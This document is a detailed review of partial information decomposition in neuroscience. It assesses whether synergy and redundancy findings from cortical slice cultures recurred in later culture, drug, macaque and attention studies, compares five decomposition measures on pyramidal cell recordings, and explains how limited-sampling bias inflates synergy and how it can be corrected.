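For each pair, they measured how well the pasts of electrodes A and B together predict whether A will record a spike in the next 8 milliseconds. This information has two parts, one from A's own past and one that B's past adds:

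I(A's next state; A's past, B's past) = I(A's next state; A's past) + TE(B → A)

PID then splits the first part into the unique information in A's past and the redundancy between the two pasts. It splits the second part, the transfer entropy, into the unique information in B's past and the synergy. Synergy arises here when the effect of B's activity depends on A's state. For example, a neuron that has just fired may not respond to an input that would otherwise trigger it.

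The slice studies left this part out when they measured synergy between two senders. Wibral and colleagues call this a slight difference and consider their use of BROJA instead of I_min more important. For a replication, however, the change of quantity matters more, because a result about a different quantity can neither confirm nor refute the original, while a result that holds under a new measure is more robust.

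In the first two recordings, most of the information came uniquely from A's own past, as one would expect of neurons with few connections. Synergy and redundancy dominated in the middle of the series. Redundancy prevailed in the last two recordings, and synergy's share of the total dropped in the last. Avalanches (cascades of firing) that spanned the whole culture became more common over the series, numbering 0, 0, 7, 50 and 73 in successive recordings. Redundancy's share jumped between the second and third recordings, when the first of these avalanches appeared.

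The late fall in synergy resembles a result from the slices, where Sherrill and colleagues found that synergy declined at long timescales once the senders became too similar, but only under I_min. Wibral and colleagues found their fall under BROJA in another kind of culture, which gives the slice result some support. The support is limited because they report synergy as a share of the total information. The four shares must add up to 1, so a surge in redundancy lowers synergy's share even if the synergy in bits stays the same.

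Synergy can also fall without any change in how the neurons combine signals. Wibral and colleagues illustrate this with an AND gate. If its inputs agree three quarters of the time instead of being independent, synergy drops from 0.5 to 0.406 bits and redundancy rises to 0.549 bits, so synergy's share of the total falls from about three fifths to about two fifths. Neurons in a culture that fires in unison receive similar inputs, which would lower synergy's share in the same way. This also applies to comparisons between brain areas or between behaviours, because the inputs nearly always differ from one to another.

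The main weakness is that the study used only one culture. The 240 pairs share 16 electrodes, so the significance tests show that the recordings differ from one another, not that cultures generally develop this way. The first two recordings are also hard to interpret, because almost every pair had a total of less than 0.001 bits, and limited-sampling bias alone can reach about 0.0002 bits in half an hour of data. Wibral and colleagues did not compare the shares with surrogate data, because they were interested in changes over time.

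Other work on developing cultures does not settle whether the findings recur. In an earlier analysis, Nicholas Timme and colleagues found that redundancy and synergy generally both increase during development, according to Lizier, Bertschinger and colleagues (2018) in *Information Decomposition of Target Effects from Multi-Source Interactions*. The two results are compatible if synergy grew in bits while its share shrank. Shorten, Priesemann and colleagues (2022), in *Early lock-in of structured and specialised information flows during neural development*, later studied developing cultures with transfer entropy, which does not isolate synergy.

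### Eleven cultures exposed to a psychedelic

A drug experiment comes closer to the kind of intervention that the slice studies lacked. In *The serotonergic psychedelic N,N-dipropyltryptamine alters information-processing dynamics*, Varley, Havert and colleagues (2024) recorded 11 slice cultures of rat somatosensory cortex at Indiana University, with John Beggs as senior author. They recorded each culture for an hour in ordinary medium with the drug's solvent added, and for an hour in a solution of dipropyltryptamine (DPT), a close relative of the psychedelic DMT. They then washed the drug out and recorded for a third hour.

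They replaced the pairwise transfer entropy of the slice studies with the multivariate version, and I_min with BROJA, which removes two of the main objections to the earlier work. But to save computing time, they first discarded every potential sender without a significant pairwise link to the receiver, so the method still misses pairs that act like the inputs of an XOR gate.

Synergy, divided by the receiver's entropy, fell under the drug and recovered after the washout, so a steady drift over the three hours is an unlikely explanation. The effect was small. Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the values, was 0.16 against the control hour and 0.25 against the washout hour. For bell-shaped data, a d of 0.16 means a randomly chosen control value exceeds a randomly chosen drug value about 55 per cent of the time. The p-values are still tiny, about 2 × 10⁻⁵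 and 3 × 10⁻¹³, because the researchers pooled the neurons of all 11 cultures into one sample. They did not compare the cultures with one another, and they acknowledge that 11 recordings would make such comparisons weak.

The average synergies are puzzlingly low. Varley and colleagues took logarithms before averaging, and the mean log synergy was −33.2 in the control hour and −35.5 under the drug. Even if these are base-2 logarithms, −33.2 corresponds to about one ten-billionth of the receiver's entropy, whereas the typical value in the rich-club study of Faber and colleagues was 2.5 per cent. Most likely, many triads had practically no synergy and the software returned tiny positive numbers for them. Such numbers weigh heavily in an average of logarithms, so the fall under the drug may partly reflect a change in how many triads had measurable synergy.

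The drug raised the entropy of the neurons' firing, which lowers the normalised synergy because synergy is divided by entropy. This seems to account for little of the fall, since the mean log entropy rose by only about 0.3 while the mean log synergy fell by 2.3.

The study did not examine where in the network synergy was highest, so it tests the slice claims only indirectly. Total transfer entropy into each neuron fell along with synergy, consistent with their close relationship in Faber and colleagues' data. The number of incoming links per neuron rose from 8.1 to 8.7 without a matching rise in synergy, which fits Timme and colleagues' finding on in-degree. Both comparisons use averages for whole conditions, and the drug changed many properties of the cultures at once. Varley and colleagues call the synergy result tentative because another redundancy measure might give a different answer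 and they considered only two senders at a time.

### Macaques reaching and grasping

In *Information-processing dynamics in neural networks of macaque cerebral cortex reflect cognitive state*, Varley, Sporns and colleagues (2023) applied the approach to living animals. Three macaques saw a cue, remembered it through a delay, and then grasped an object. The researchers recorded from three areas involved in grasping: AIP in the parietal lobe, F5 in the premotor cortex, and the primary motor cortex, M1. For each phase of the task, they inferred a network with multivariate transfer entropy and decomposed every triad in it.

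Newman and colleagues report that many of the slice results recurred, including a rich club and higher synergy in neurons with many links (a high degree). Synergy also rose with the clustering coefficient, the share of a neuron's neighbours that have links to each other. This agrees with Sherrill and colleagues' finding that synergy is higher in triads with recurrent links, because a recurrent link between two senders raises their receiver's clustering coefficient.

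The macaque study used new animals, but its analysts were not independent of the slice group. Thomas Varley, who also led the DPT study, worked with Ehren Newman, Samantha Sherrill and Beggs on the review that reports these matches. Olaf Sporns had studied slice cultures with Beggs years earlier. *Patterns of information flow in local cortical networks* (Nigam, Sporns and colleagues, 2014), which came from that work, found that 20 per cent of the neurons in 15 cultures accounted for 80 per cent of the information flow. The macaque study's other authors include researchers at the German Primate Center in Göttingen.

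The rich club has somewhat broader support than the synergy results. The Göttingen researchers had already described one in *Uniting functional network topology and oscillations in the fronto-parietal single unit network*, which covers 12 recording sessions with three macaques and uses synchronous firing instead of transfer entropy to identify links. The species, brain areas and task match those of the later study, so the two may share recordings. Even so, the rich club does not depend on one way of detecting links, though its existence doesn't show that synergy is higher inside it.

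The macaque result on degree may not be a replication. Timme and colleagues found that synergy in the slices did not rise with the receiver's in-degree. Newman and colleagues report that synergy in the macaques correlated positively with "target degree", but they do not separate incoming from outgoing links. If the term refers to incoming links, their result contradicts that of Timme and colleagues. If it covers both kinds, their result is closer to Faber and colleagues' finding on rich clubs.

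The change of method alone could produce a contradiction. The multivariate method accepts a sender only if it adds information beyond what the senders already in the set provide. A receiver with many accepted inputs therefore has inputs that complement each other, so the selection partly explains the higher synergy in such neurons. It may also help explain why synergy outweighed redundancy in the macaque recordings overall.

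### What changes when the animal moves

Unlike cultures, recordings from a behaving animal can also show whether synergy and redundancy change with what the animal is doing. Newman and colleagues report that redundancy increased sharply relative to synergy while the monkeys reached and grasped. Synergy in AIP was highest while the monkeys fixated and saw the cue, and dropped during movement. In M1, synergy was lowest during the memory delay and rose sharply during movement.

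Varley and Sporns's team also compared processing within and between areas. Processing within each area was high throughout the task. They found no processing between areas during the memory delay, but during movement it involved all three areas, mostly in the feedback direction. Different grasps changed which neurons took part in the network, although the overall amount of information stayed the same.

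Newman and colleagues selected links the same way in every phase, so the selection procedure probably doesn't explain the rise in redundancy. They suggest that the brain duplicates the "move" signal so that it reaches distant muscles reliably. But the target in each triad is another cortical neuron, not a muscle. Many neurons change their firing when a movement starts, and this shared timing could raise redundancy whether or not it makes the signal more reliable.

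Another set of recordings offers a partial check. In *Quantifying dynamical high-order interdependencies from the O-information* (2020), the animal reported its decision at the end of the task with a saccade, a quick eye movement. The O-information is a single number for a whole group of neurons, positive when redundancy outweighs synergy and negative when the reverse is true. Information flow between the neurons peaked about 300 milliseconds after the signal to move, by which time, according to the journal version, the saccade had on average just happened. The O-information peaked later, at about 400 milliseconds.

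Net redundancy thus increased around a movement in a second task and with a different measure. However, the O-information is a net value, so its peak could come from a rise in redundancy or a fall in synergy. The increase was also clear in the neurons that carried information about the decision. Once the animal has decided, these neurons are bound to carry much of the same information, which could explain the peak without appealing to reliable transmission to the muscles.

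### Attention and the layers of visual cortex

Das, Sheffield and colleagues (2024) at Yale University used PID more loosely in *Brain-state mediated modulation of inter-laminar dependencies in visual cortex*. They recorded 337 single neurons in two macaques in V4, a visual area that attention strongly affects. Their electrodes spanned the depth of the cortex, so they could assign each neuron to the superficial, input or deep layers. The monkeys watched two striped patches and had to respond when one changed its orientation. A cue directed their attention to either the patch that the recorded neurons responded to or the other one.

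Das and colleagues inferred changes in shared and unique information from two statistical models instead of calculating PID atoms from the recordings. They pooled the spikes in each layer and fitted both models to them. They used a pairwise model to measure how strongly one layer's activity depended on another's, which they interpreted as unique plus shared information. They used a network model to measure the same dependence while accounting for the other layers, which they interpreted as mainly unique information. If the pairwise dependence falls while the network dependence rises, then on this interpretation the shared part must have fallen. If both rise, the shared part could have risen, fallen or stayed the same.

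At delays longer than 60 milliseconds, attention weakened the pairwise dependencies and strengthened the network dependencies. Das and colleagues concluded that attention strengthens unique dependencies between the input and superficial layers but weakens shared dependencies within those layers. Unique dependencies within layers also grew stronger, which they had not expected. They saw the same pattern when they compared successful with unsuccessful behaviour.

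The inference about shared information could be wrong because the dependence in the network model, like a conditional mutual information, may include synergy as well as unique information. If attention lowered unique information by one unit and raised synergy by two, with no change in redundancy, the pairwise dependence would fall by one unit and the network dependence would rise by one. The method would then indicate less sharing, although the amount of sharing was the same. Das and colleagues checked their interpretation on artificial data that contained only unique and shared dependencies, so the check could not reveal this problem.

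The study is independent of the Indiana group and shows that a change in attention alters how cortical layers depend on each other. But it does not estimate synergy separately, so it cannot confirm or contradict the slice claims about synergy.

### Which claims recurred

The table lists the main claims from the slice cultures, then the new claims from the later studies. "Not retested" means none of the studies discussed here tested the claim again.

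| Claim | Later evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Cortical networks contain a rich club | Present in macaques, with links from synchrony and from multivariate transfer entropy | Recurred in another preparation |
| Synergy is higher among well-connected neurons | Rises with degree in macaques | Recurred only within one group of authors |
| Synergy is higher when the senders have links to each other | Rises with the clustering coefficient in macaques | Recurred only within one group of authors, with a related quantity |
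| Synergy follows transfer entropy | Both fall in cultures exposed to DPT | Recurred only within one group of authors, indirectly |
| Synergy does not rise with the receiver's in-degree | Rises with "target degree" in macaques | Contradicted, if the term means incoming links |
| Synergy falls when neurons become too similar | Synergy's share falls late in one maturing culture | Recurred in another preparation, for a different kind of synergy |
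| Synergy rises with the senders' out-degree | None | Not retested |
| Synergy rises with the senders' correlation at short timescales | None | Not retested |
| Feedback links go with lower normalised synergy | None | Not retested |
| Synergy's share rises and then falls as a culture matures | A later study used only transfer entropy | Not retested |
| DPT lowers synergy | None | Not retested |
| Redundancy rises during movement | Net redundancy peaks around a saccade | Recurred in another task, with a net measure |
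| Attention weakens shared dependencies within layers of V4 | None | Not retested |

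## Five decompositions of the same pyramidal cell data

The measures that give the same result for the AND gate give opposite results for an even simpler system, the two-bit copy. Its sources, X₁ and X₂, are independent fair bits, and its target is the pair (X₁, X₂). Each source carries 1 bit about the target, and together they carry 2. The PID equations then make synergy equal to the redundancy, R, and give each source 1 − R bits of unique information, but they allow R to be anything from 0 to 1 bit.

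I_min and MMI both give 1 bit of redundancy, which leaves 1 bit of synergy and no unique information. MMI gives 1 bit of redundancy because each source carries 1 bit. I_min gives the same result because either source always narrows the target's four possible values to two, so the specific information is 1 bit for every value. Neither formula takes into account that the two sources rule out different values.

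BROJA gives each source 1 bit of unique information, with no redundancy or synergy. The target's value determines both sources, so BROJA's search includes only the real distribution, which leaves no excess to count as synergy. The result also fits BROJA's interpretation in terms of rewards, because an agent who sees X₁ can always win a bet on the first bit of the target, while an agent who sees X₂ can only guess.

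Harder, Salge and Polani agreed that the redundancy should be zero. *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (Liardi, Down and colleagues, 2026) recounts their objection that I_min compares amounts of information and ignores its content. Harder and colleagues proposed the identity property, which requires the redundancy to equal the mutual information between the two sources when the target is a copy of them. A weaker version, independent identity, requires only that the redundancy be zero when the target is a copy of two independent sources.

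The opposing argument starts by renaming the target's four values A, B, C and D. If the value is A, one source rules out C and D, and the other rules out B and D. Both rule out D, so they share information even though they are independent. Nothing in the probabilities indicates that the target consists of two separate bits. *On extractable shared information* (2017) mentions a game-theoretic argument for the same conclusion, but adds that a full bit of shared information is generally considered too much.

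### Two inputs to one cell

*A Comparison of Partial Information Decompositions* (Kay, Schulz and Phillips, 2022) examines how much such disagreements matter for real neurons, using the layer 5b pyramidal cell. This large cortical neuron has two separate sets of input branches. The basal dendrites feed directly into the cell body, where spikes begin, while the apical dendrites are much further away, at the top of a long trunk. Strong apical input can set off a calcium spike in the trunk, which boosts the cell's response to basal input. If apical input mainly amplifies in this way, it should contribute synergy but little or no unique information.

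The data came from an earlier experiment by Schulz and colleagues on 15 neurons from rat somatosensory cortex. They injected current into the cell body, to stand in for basal input, and into the apical dendrite, using at least 25 combinations of current strengths per neuron. They then repeated the injections while inhibiting the apical dendrite with puffs of baclofen, a drug that activates GABA-B receptors.

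Kay and colleagues divided the recordings into 120-millisecond bins and sorted each input into four levels and the output into no spikes, one spike, or two or more. Each neuron's data contained exactly the same combinations of currents in both conditions, so unlike in the maturing culture, a change in the inputs cannot explain a change in synergy. The experimenters controlled both currents, so the sources are known causes of the spikes.

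The researchers compared five decompositions. Besides BROJA, they used:

- I_dep, which James and colleagues introduced in *Unique Information via Dependency Constraints* (2017). It derives unique information from a series of maximum-entropy distributions that each preserve some of the dependencies among the variables.
- I_ccs, by Ince, which counts changes in surprise that the sources have in common.
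- I_pm, by Finn and Lizier, which separates what makes an outcome more likely from what makes it less likely, and takes a minimum over the sources for each.
- I_sx, by Makkeh and colleagues, which measures how much more likely the target's actual value becomes when an observer learns that at least one source has its observed value.

I_ccs, I_pm and I_sx are pointwise measures, which assign a redundancy to each combination of outcomes and then average. On the two-bit copy, BROJA, I_dep and I_ccs give zero redundancy, and I_pm gives 1 bit. I_sx gives 0.415 bits, because learning that at least one source has its observed value eliminates one of the four possibilities.

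The table shows the medians for the 15 neurons without baclofen, as percentages of the total information that the two inputs carried about the spikes. That total ranged from 0.49 to 0.93 bits. The last two columns give the median change within a neuron, in percentage points, when baclofen was present.

| Decomposition | Unique basal | Unique apical | Shared | Synergy | Change in shared | Change in synergy |
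|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BROJA | 49.7 | 0.7 | 11.9 | 38.6 | −7.4 | −14.9 |
| I_dep | 51.9 | 10.3 | 5.4 | 32.2 | −2.5 | −10.6 |
| I_ccs | 47.7 | 6.7 | 7.4 | 34.3 | −2.4 | −9.9 |
| I_pm | −27.8 | −67.8 | 86.6 | 112.4 | +2.5 | −6.5 |
| I_sx | 18.5 | −24.2 | 38.3 | 65.1 | +2.7 | −4.3 |

BROJA, I_dep and I_ccs give broadly similar results. I_pm and I_sx give far more synergy and shared information, and their ranges for these two atoms do not overlap those of the other three methods. Under I_pm, the synergy exceeds the total information, which Kay and colleagues call nonsensical.

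The methods agree much better on the changes within each neuron. Median synergy differs by 80 percentage points between methods, while the median change in synergy differs by about 11. Synergy fell significantly under all five methods (p < 0.001), but the size of the fall is less certain, since BROJA's figure is more than three times that of I_sx. For shared information, even the direction of the change depends on the method. BROJA, I_dep and I_ccs show a significant fall, I_pm shows no significant change, and I_sx shows a significant rise.

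Kay and colleagues found a similar split in a detailed computer model of the cell, which received 0 to 300 basal and 0 to 200 apical inputs. Calculated from the unique terms they report, synergy is 46 to 52 per cent of the total for BROJA, I_dep and I_ccs, 72 per cent for I_sx and 76 per cent for I_pm. The gap between I_pm and BROJA is 24 percentage points here, compared with about 74 in the recorded cells, so readers cannot convert one measure's results into the other's by subtracting a fixed amount.

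### How much the equations settle

Some of the agreement would have occurred whatever the measures. Besides the net synergy, the equations fix the difference between the two unique terms, which always equals the difference between the two single-source informations. Kay and colleagues use this identity to show that control of the spikes shifts towards the basal input. The basal lead had a median of 44.6 per cent of the total without baclofen and 74.5 per cent with it. All five methods give these same values, so their agreement adds no evidence. (The medians the paper prints for the unique terms of I_sx under baclofen, 19.2 and −22.2, appear to be misprints, because they are only about 41 points apart.)

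The ordinary mutual informations also limit synergy for any measure without negative atoms. Synergy must be at least the net synergy and at most the information that the apical input adds when the basal input is already known. The medians of these lower and upper limits were 26.9 and 38.8 per cent without the drug, and 13.6 and 22.4 per cent with baclofen. Because the two ranges don't overlap, every non-negative measure must give a lower median synergy under baclofen.

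Shared information can be anything from zero up to the information the apical input carries on its own, which has a median of 16.3 per cent without the drug and 5.2 per cent with it. These ranges overlap, so whether shared information rises or falls with the drug depends on the measure.

The basal input was more informative in every neuron, so the limits also imply that MMI would give medians of 16.3 per cent shared information and 38.8 per cent synergy. These values are close to BROJA's, even though the two measures disagree completely about the two-bit copy. The identity property therefore doesn't explain the split in the pyramidal cell data.

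### Negative atoms

The split comes from how the measures treat a source that carries little information. A misleading observation has negative pointwise information. For example, a forecast of sunshine on a day when it rains makes the actual outcome look less likely. Mutual information averages over all observations and is never negative, but the atoms of a pointwise decomposition can be. Kay and colleagues call a negative unique term "unique misinformation".

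Negative values can arise when a source is merely uninformative, although the term suggests that the apical input points an observer towards the wrong number of spikes. Suppose X₁ is an exact copy of a fair bit T, and X₂ is an unrelated coin flip. Every non-negative measure gives X₁ 1 bit of unique information and leaves the other atoms at zero. Under I_sx, learning that at least one source has its observed value raises the probability of T's actual value from one half to two thirds, which counts as 0.415 bits of redundancy. X₂ carries no information about T, so its unique information must be −0.415 bits to cancel the redundancy. The synergy is also 0.415 bits. I_pm gives 1 bit of redundancy, 1 bit of synergy and −1 bit of unique information for X₂.

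The apical input carried only about a sixth of the total information by itself, which may account for much of its "misinformation". This would also explain why its unique term under I_pm fell from −67.8 to −81.7 per cent when baclofen made the apical input even less informative.

Negative atoms follow from how I_pm and I_sx are defined. Both measures divide information into an informative and a misinformative part, decompose each part into non-negative atoms, and subtract the misinformative atoms from the informative ones. If the final atoms are gains and losses, a gain can exceed the net total, so Kay and colleagues' term "nonsensical" seems too harsh. But readers then cannot interpret 112 per cent synergy as a share of the information the neuron transmits.

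### Properties that cannot hold together

I_pm and I_sx accept negative atoms in return for a chain rule. For a target with two components, the redundancy about the whole should equal the redundancy about the first component plus the redundancy about the second once the first is known:

R(T₁, T₂) = R(T₁) + R(T₂ | T₁)

Mutual information obeys such a rule, and it would let researchers analyse a complex stimulus one feature at a time. Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025), in *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition*, proved what it costs. For two or more sources, no PID can have all three of these properties:

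- no atom is ever negative;
- redundancy obeys the chain rule for targets;
- renaming the values of a variable, without merging any, leaves the atoms unchanged.

The proof uses a relabelled version of the two-bit copy. The sources, X₁ and X₂, are again two independent fair bits, and the target consists of X₁ and Z, where Z is the XOR of X₁ and X₂. This target is equivalent to a copy of the two sources because X₁ and Z together determine X₂.

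We apply the chain rule with X₁ first. X₂ carries no information about X₁, so the sources share no information about it. Once X₁ is known, the source X₁ adds no information about Z, so the sources share none in this term either. The total redundancy is 0.

If we start with Z, the first term is 0 because neither source alone carries any information about Z. Once Z is known, each source determines the other, so both determine X₁ and share 1 bit about it, which brings the total to 1. Reordering the target's components only renames the target and should not change the redundancy, yet here it changes from 0 to 1.

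Matthias and colleagues also show that any two of the three properties are compatible, and that the proof needs only two conditions weaker than full non-negativity: a source with no information about the target shares none, and two sources with complete information share all of it. I_ccs meets both conditions, although its atoms can be negative. I_sx and I_pm fail the first, as the coin flip showed. This explains why I_ccs behaves like BROJA on the pyramidal cells, where one source carries so little information.

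A second conflict is that the identity property contradicts a non-negative decomposition on Williams and Beer's scheme for three or more sources, as Rauh and colleagues proved in *Reconsidering unique information* (2014). For example, the three sources could be two independent fair bits and their XOR, with a target consisting of all three. Each source carries 1 bit about the target, but the target has only 2 bits of entropy, so at least two of the sources must share information about it. Yet every pair of sources is independent, and the target is a relabelled copy of any pair, so the identity property allows no sharing. Matthias and colleagues showed that even the weaker independent identity leads to this contradiction, and that the earlier proof relied on relabelling without listing it as an assumption.

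*Partial Information Decomposition When Some Sources Are Known* (Gutknecht, 2026) considers an observer who already knows one source. One approach is to decompose the information from all the sources and then remove what the known source provides. Another is to fix the known source's value, decompose the information from the other sources, and average the results over the known source's values. Gutknecht proved that these two approaches cannot always agree if there are three or more sources and no atom is negative.

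In Gutknecht's example, a context bit C determines which of two sources copies the target and which is constant. The sources share no information when C is known, but when it isn't, any non-negative measure must find at least 0.123 bits shared between them. This matters for work like the mouse culture studies, which set aside the receiver's own past before decomposing the rest. Treating that past as a third source could change the amount of synergy they find.

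### Is there a right measure?

Liardi and colleagues count 19 measures, up from about a dozen in Newman and colleagues' review, and check them against about 20 proposed properties. BROJA satisfies the most, with 16, and I_ccs the fewest, with five. Only I_pm and I_sx obey the chain rule for targets. When Liardi and colleagues grouped the measures by their properties, I_ccs joined I_pm and I_sx in a cluster far from the others. On the pyramidal cell data, however, its results resembled those of BROJA and I_dep instead, so a measure's properties can be a poor guide to its results.

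Some researchers still hope to find a single right measure. *A novel approach to multivariate redundancy and synergy* (Kolchinsky, 2019) proposes five axioms and proves that only one redundancy measure satisfies them. This measure equals the most information a signal could carry about the target while being no more useful than any single source for any decision. Kolchinsky defines synergy separately and drops the assumption that redundancy and synergy fit together like overlapping sets, so the parts need not add up to the total.

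Liardi and colleagues fed the known theorems into an automatic theorem prover and found that, for two sources, every property on their list except the chain rule is compatible with Williams and Beer's axioms. No existing measure has all of these compatible properties, so a better measure may be possible within the original scheme, or some incompatibilities may remain undiscovered.

Kay and colleagues acknowledge that the pyramidal cell data cannot show which measure is right, because nobody knows the true synergy of a neuron. They recommend BROJA, I_dep and I_ccs for data like theirs because the three give similar results and because those results fit what physiologists expect of these cells. Neither reason is strong. A different set of measures might have produced a different majority. And if the expectation of apical amplification helps to select a measure, that measure's results are no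 longer independent evidence of apical amplification.

Liardi and colleagues argue that the choice of measure should depend on the question. A researcher who wants to treat atoms as amounts of transmitted information needs them to be non-negative. Someone interested in how single observations change beliefs may prefer a pointwise measure, and someone whose target has several components may value the chain rule. For noisy data, they recommend measures that change smoothly with the probabilities, a property I_ccs lacks.

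This advice works fairly well for the pyramidal cells. The target is a single spike count, so the chain rule is of little use, and the question is how much the apical input adds to what the neuron transmits. That favours a non-negative measure and would have excluded I_pm and I_sx before anyone saw the results. But it leaves BROJA and I_dep, which give median unique apical information of 0.7 and 10.3 per cent respectively. Apical amplification requires this term to be small, so BROJA supports it more strongly. An argument from decision-making supports BROJA, but critics quoted by Liardi and colleagues consider it too narrow and say the measure can introduce artificial correlations between the sources.

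A more sceptical view is that the incompatibilities undermine the whole scheme. *Multivariate Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) concludes that Williams and Beer's lattice of atoms fails for general systems of many variables, and defines unique and synergistic information separately instead. Rauh and colleagues had also concluded that extending BROJA to more than two sources would require a different structure. These objections are serious for decomposing the inputs of a whole circuit, but less so for the pyramidal cells, because a two-source decomposition can have both non-negative atoms and the identity property.

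The pyramidal cell data suggest a different sceptical argument, which seems harder to answer. The conclusions that hold under every non-negative measure already follow from Shannon's quantities, so a sceptic could report the limits on synergy and leave out the decomposition. This would lose little of the evidence about baclofen, but it would lose the estimate of where the synergy lies between those limits.

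### What to report when measures disagree

Agreement between measures on the sign of a change is informative only if they could have disagreed. I_pm and I_sx could have disagreed with the other measures about the fall in synergy under baclofen, because the limits apply only to non-negative measures, so their agreement is informative. The sign of the change in shared information depends on the measure, so any report of that change should name the measure used.

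All five methods rank synergy above shared information and unique basal information above unique apical information, but the equations guarantee both orders in these neurons. The equations do not determine whether synergy or unique basal information is larger. In the medians without baclofen, unique basal information is larger under BROJA, I_dep and I_ccs, and synergy is larger under I_pm and I_sx. A claim that synergy is the cell's "dominant" mode would therefore depend on the measure.

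Differences within a neuron are more reliable because most of the disagreement between measures cancels. Median shared information under I_pm exceeded BROJA's by about 75 points without baclofen and 83 points with it. Subtracting one condition from the other removes most of this gap, but the remaining difference of about 8 points is enough to reverse a small change. A within-neuron comparison is therefore safe only when the effect is larger than the change in this gap.

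The same caution applies to Sherrill and colleagues' finding that synergy rises with recurrent links in mouse cultures. The finding held under both I_min and BROJA, but neither measure allows negative atoms. I_pm or I_sx, which do, could still give a different result.

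## How limited data inflates synergy

A redundancy measure determines the atoms only if the probabilities are known, and experimenters must estimate the probabilities from a limited number of trials or time bins. Chance patterns in a small sample look like information. The resulting error, called limited-sampling bias, raises synergy much more than redundancy. Neuroscientists have corrected ordinary mutual information for this bias since the 1990s, but *Sampling bias corrections for discrete and Gaussian partial information decompositions* (Lorenz, Engel and colleagues, 2026) was the first systematic study of its effect on PID.

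### Information from chance

Suppose a neuron fires with probability one half whichever of two stimuli appears. An experimenter presents each stimulus ten times and happens to see six responses to the first and four to the second. A plug-in estimate, which treats these observed frequencies as the true probabilities, gives 0.029 bits of information about the stimulus, although the true value is zero.

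Four responses to the first stimulus and six to the second would also give 0.029 bits. Mutual information cannot be negative, so chance differences in opposite directions do not cancel. Averaging over many neurons reduces the scatter of the estimates but leaves the bias.

Ince, Schultz and Panzeri (2015), in *Estimating Information-Theoretic Quantities*, give an approximate formula for the average bias. In this section, S is the number of values the target can take and R is the number of values each source can take, not synergy and redundancy. If every response can follow every stimulus, the formula becomes

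bias of I(T; X) ≈ (S − 1)(R − 1) / (2N ln 2)

where N is the total number of trials. For the neuron above, with S = 2, R = 2 and N = 20, the bias is about 0.036 bits. The approximation is reliable only when each response occurs many times with each stimulus.

### Why synergy suffers most

If two neurons each have R possible responses, they have R² joint responses, so R² replaces R in the formula for the bias of their joint information. Adding a second useless neuron to the example gives the joint information a bias of about 0.108 bits, three times that of either neuron alone, because the same 20 trials are used to estimate the probabilities of more response combinations.

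Synergy minus redundancy equals the joint information minus the two single-source informations. Subtracting the biases in the same way gives

bias of (synergy − redundancy) ≈ (S − 1)(R − 1)² / (2N ln 2)

This bias is always positive, and it applies to every redundancy measure because it involves only Shannon's quantities. Limited data therefore bias any comparison between synergy and redundancy towards synergy. The bias grows quickly with the number of response levels, and is nine times as large with four levels as with two.

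The measure determines how the bias divides between the two atoms. Lorenz and colleagues show this using the union information, which is the joint information without the synergy. Under MMI, the union information equals the larger of the two single-source informations. Under BROJA, it is the minimum found by the search over distributions, and it depends only on the two source-target pairs. Each pair has only S × R combinations of values, so the bias of the union information grows roughly as S × R / N, while the bias of the joint information grows as S × R² / N.

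Synergy is the joint information minus the union information, so its bias also grows as S × R² / N. Redundancy is the sum of the single-source informations minus the union information, and its bias grows at most as S × R / N. For BROJA, this argument rests on a conjecture that Lorenz and colleagues confirmed in simulations but did not prove. Their simulations with I_min showed the same imbalance.

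With discrete data, the bias is also larger when the sources carry little information, because more responses remain possible for each target value. The bias can therefore differ between an informative and an uninformative brain area even with the same number of trials and response levels.

### Estimating the bias and removing it

Lorenz and colleagues adapted two corrections from earlier work on mutual information. Quadratic extrapolation uses the fact that the bias shrinks smoothly as N grows:

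1. Calculate the synergy from all the trials, then from random halves and quarters of them.
2. Fit the curve I + a/N + b/N² to the results.
3. Take I, the value the curve approaches as N becomes infinite, as the corrected estimate.

For example, if the synergy is 0.095 bits with all the trials, 0.150 with half and 0.290 with a quarter, the fitted curve levels off at 0.05 bits. Lorenz and colleagues repeated the split 20 times and averaged the results.

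In shuffle subtraction, the analyst randomly reassigns the target values to trials, so that the sources no longer carry any information about the target. Any synergy in the shuffled data must come from limited sampling. The analyst averages this synergy over 20 shuffles and subtracts the average from the original estimate.

In the simulations, extrapolation usually left discrete synergy slightly too high, because it ignores the smaller terms of the bias. Shuffling usually left it slightly too low, because shuffled data contain no information and so have a larger bias than the real data. Lorenz and colleagues recommend a merged correction, which takes a weighted average of the two bias estimates. They chose the weights using simulations with known answers, giving more weight to shuffling when the sources carry little information. These weights performed only slightly better than equal weights.

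Each method corrects the synergy, the joint information and the single-source information terms, then obtains the other atoms from the PID equations, so the corrected atoms still add up to the corrected total.

The discrete corrections worked well in simulations when N was greater than 4 × S × R², but meeting this condition does not make the corrections unnecessary. In simulations with 512 trials and equal numbers of target values and response levels, the merged correction stayed accurate up to six levels, while uncorrected estimates had small errors only with two.

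Ince and colleagues point out that a researcher who only wants to know whether two variables are related doesn't need to correct the plug-in estimate for bias, and can instead compare it with surrogate data that have the same bias. Corrections add scatter, which makes a real relationship harder to detect.

### How large the error is in real recordings

Lorenz and colleagues applied BROJA and their corrections to three published sets of neural recordings. The targets were whether a tone was high or low, a mouse's position on a virtual track, and which of 399 short sound segments a monkey was hearing. The sources were always two neurons recorded together. The numbers of samples available are averages per recording session.

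| Recording | S | R | Samples the rule requires | Samples available | Excess of plug-in over corrected synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse auditory cortex | 2 | 3 | 72 | 140 | about 60% |
| Mouse hippocampus | 12 | 2 | 192 | 870 | about 200% |
| Monkey auditory cortex | 399 | 2 | 6,384 | 43,092 | about 800% |

All three datasets satisfy the rule, yet the plug-in synergy was about 1.6, 3 and 9 times the corrected value. The monkey data had the largest relative error, even though they had the most samples relative to the requirement. The formula from Ince and colleagues gives a bias in the joint information of about 0.04 bits for the mouse auditory data, 0.03 for the hippocampus and 0.02 for the monkey. The monkey data therefore probably had the smallest bias in bits, but a large relative error because they contained very little real synergy.

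Redundancy hardly changed after correction, so in both auditory datasets synergy exceeded redundancy in the plug-in estimates but not in the corrected ones. Relying on the uncorrected values would have led to the wrong conclusion about which form of coding was dominant.

Synergy still stayed above zero in all three datasets after shuffle subtraction, which tends to remove too much. Lorenz and colleagues say this proves that the synergy is genuine. "Proves" is a little strong, because they have no theorem guaranteeing that shuffle subtraction removes too much. But the corrected results were also almost identical when they used only half of the data, whereas any sizeable leftover bias should have grown. The merged estimate agrees with the other two, but this is weaker evidence because it is an average of them.

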